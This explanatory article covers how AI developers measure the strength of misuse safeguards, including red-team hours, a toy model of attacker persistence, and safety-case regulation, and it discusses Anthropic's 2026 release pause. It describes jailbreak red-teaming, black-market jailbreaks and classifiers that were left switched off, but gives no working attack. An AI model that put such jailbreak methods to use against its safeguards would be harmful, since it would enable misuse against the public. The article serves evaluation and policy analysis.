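The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten the assistant to fulfill after each hour of work. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The measure of effort also includes the extra hours an attacker would lose to account bans.

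The second step is to estimate how many attackers would persist for that long. Suppose someone needs *t* hours to reach a certain chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and would need *E* more hours to get past the safeguards for the same requests. Then:

chance of success after *t* + *E* hours with safeguards = chance of success after *t* hours without them

The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how long attackers are willing to spend. In an invented group of 100 attackers a year, 60 give up after 100 hours, 30 after 300 hours and 10 after 1,000 hours. The project takes 250 hours with an assistant that has no safeguards, and a fifth of those who finish it succeed. For simplicity, nobody in this example can succeed without the assistant.

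| Hours needed to get past the safeguards | Total hours | Attackers who finish | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 40 | 8 |
| 40 | 290 | 40 | 8 |
| 100 | 350 | 10 | 2 |
| 700 | 950 | 10 | 2 |
| 800 | 1,050 | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards that take 40 hours to beat prevent nothing here, while safeguards that take 100 hours prevent three-quarters of the successes. Raising the time to 700 hours prevents no more. How long real attackers persist would vary more smoothly, but the value of an extra hour would still depend on how many of them were about to give up.

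The third step is to convert these successes into an estimate of the harm the assistant adds. The developer releases the assistant only if this estimate is below the threshold.

Finally, the developer has red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses after release, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds the threshold, so response time matters as much as the initial strength of the safeguards.

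Prevalence is not a direct input to these calculations, but monitoring ordinary traffic could help with two of the inputs. It could give evidence about how many people attempt serious misuse and reveal that a new jailbreak is spreading.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The least certain inputs are the number of attackers and their persistence, which come from expert judgement. If 20 of the attackers in the table, instead of 10, would spend 1,000 hours, a safeguard that takes 100 hours to beat would allow four successes a year instead of two. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

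They also assume that the number of attempts stays the same after someone publishes a jailbreak, although an easy method might attract new attackers. Monitoring may not correct the estimate quickly, because a company may know about much less misuse than actually occurs. Zhang and colleagues report large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

The example covers only novices, a limit that is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations. They add that criminals and political hackers now run similar campaigns. A safety case about novices would give no assurance about any of these groups.

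The red-team test could make the safeguards look too strong. In normal operation, the imaginary developer fixes newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, but in the test it also makes a fix whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests. Clymer and colleagues consider this fair because a novice working on a long project would gain little from more than three answers a day. But an attacker using an AI agent for hacking might need hundreds of steps in a day, and could keep using a jailbreak that the test would have removed after the third request.

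The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues support this by citing the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can leave them off by mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic lowered the verdict from its February report. Red-teaming the working classifiers would not have revealed this gap, though the gap isn't evidence that any contractor misused the model.

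Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not yet handle harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. The Times estimated that Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have produced about 6 million if the response had taken a month.

Even an uncertain safety case lets critics see which assumption they disagree with. Developers have begun to use the format. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusions about misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) with eight main claims. The claims use terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", which are harder to check than a numerical threshold.

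### What official texts require

The official texts mostly set a standard, such as adequacy, and leave developers to choose how to measure it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, published in February 2025, has five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow in their example. A developer states which attackers and harms its safeguards must deal with, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans for further assessment after release, and explains why this is enough. The principles don't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours, but their advice on recruiting and motivating red-teamers favours worst-case testing over measuring prevalence.

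The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to choosing between the two measures. Its 2025 safety chapter calls for appropriate mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Low prevalence in ordinary traffic would not be enough to show such robustness. But the code does not define "sufficiently", and companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

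California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they review the adequacy of their mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not define adequacy, but it does define a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm like Grok's, spread over a very large number of victims, does not easily fit that definition.

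US federal guidance also sets no fixed measure. In January 2025, the standards agency NIST issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance on the misuse of AI models, which advises developers to manage misuse risk before they deploy a model but sets no pass mark for safeguards. More recently, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators with employee-like access. Those steps concern who checks safeguards and don't specify what result a safeguard must achieve.

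A flexible standard has advantages, because a fixed attack success rate would soon be out of date and developers could meet it by choosing easy attacks. But a flexible standard also lets two companies both call their safeguards adequate based on completely different evidence.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic applied a standard of this kind to itself in November 2026. Amodei wrote in a November 30 essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

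The release pause is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The six weeks are therefore not a deadline for fixing the classifiers. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to work on safeguards, security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others.

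As quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei gives no test for ending the release pause. He sets no target for recall, false positives or the hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, and doesn't say who will decide that the classifiers are good enough. He also doesn't explain what was wrong with them. They might have missed too much misuse, been too easy to jailbreak, or blocked too many harmless requests to be practical on a more capable model.

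The pause delayed some launches, which is still good evidence that Anthropic's standard can affect its decisions. But when Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders won't be able to tell from this statement whether the classifiers improved or the company accepted a lower standard. Its embedded evaluators, which include METR and SecureBio, may be better able to tell.

Amodei wants the law to require similar restraint from other companies. He proposed stopping companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). CyberScoop reports that he also suggested letting a federal body decide when a pause is warranted. That body would have to work out what counts as a corresponding improvement.

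Anthropic's own standard may not be the right starting point. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he calls even the best practice that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate", because he is worried about the race to build superintelligence, and a classifier that stops every current jailbreak would not address that concern.
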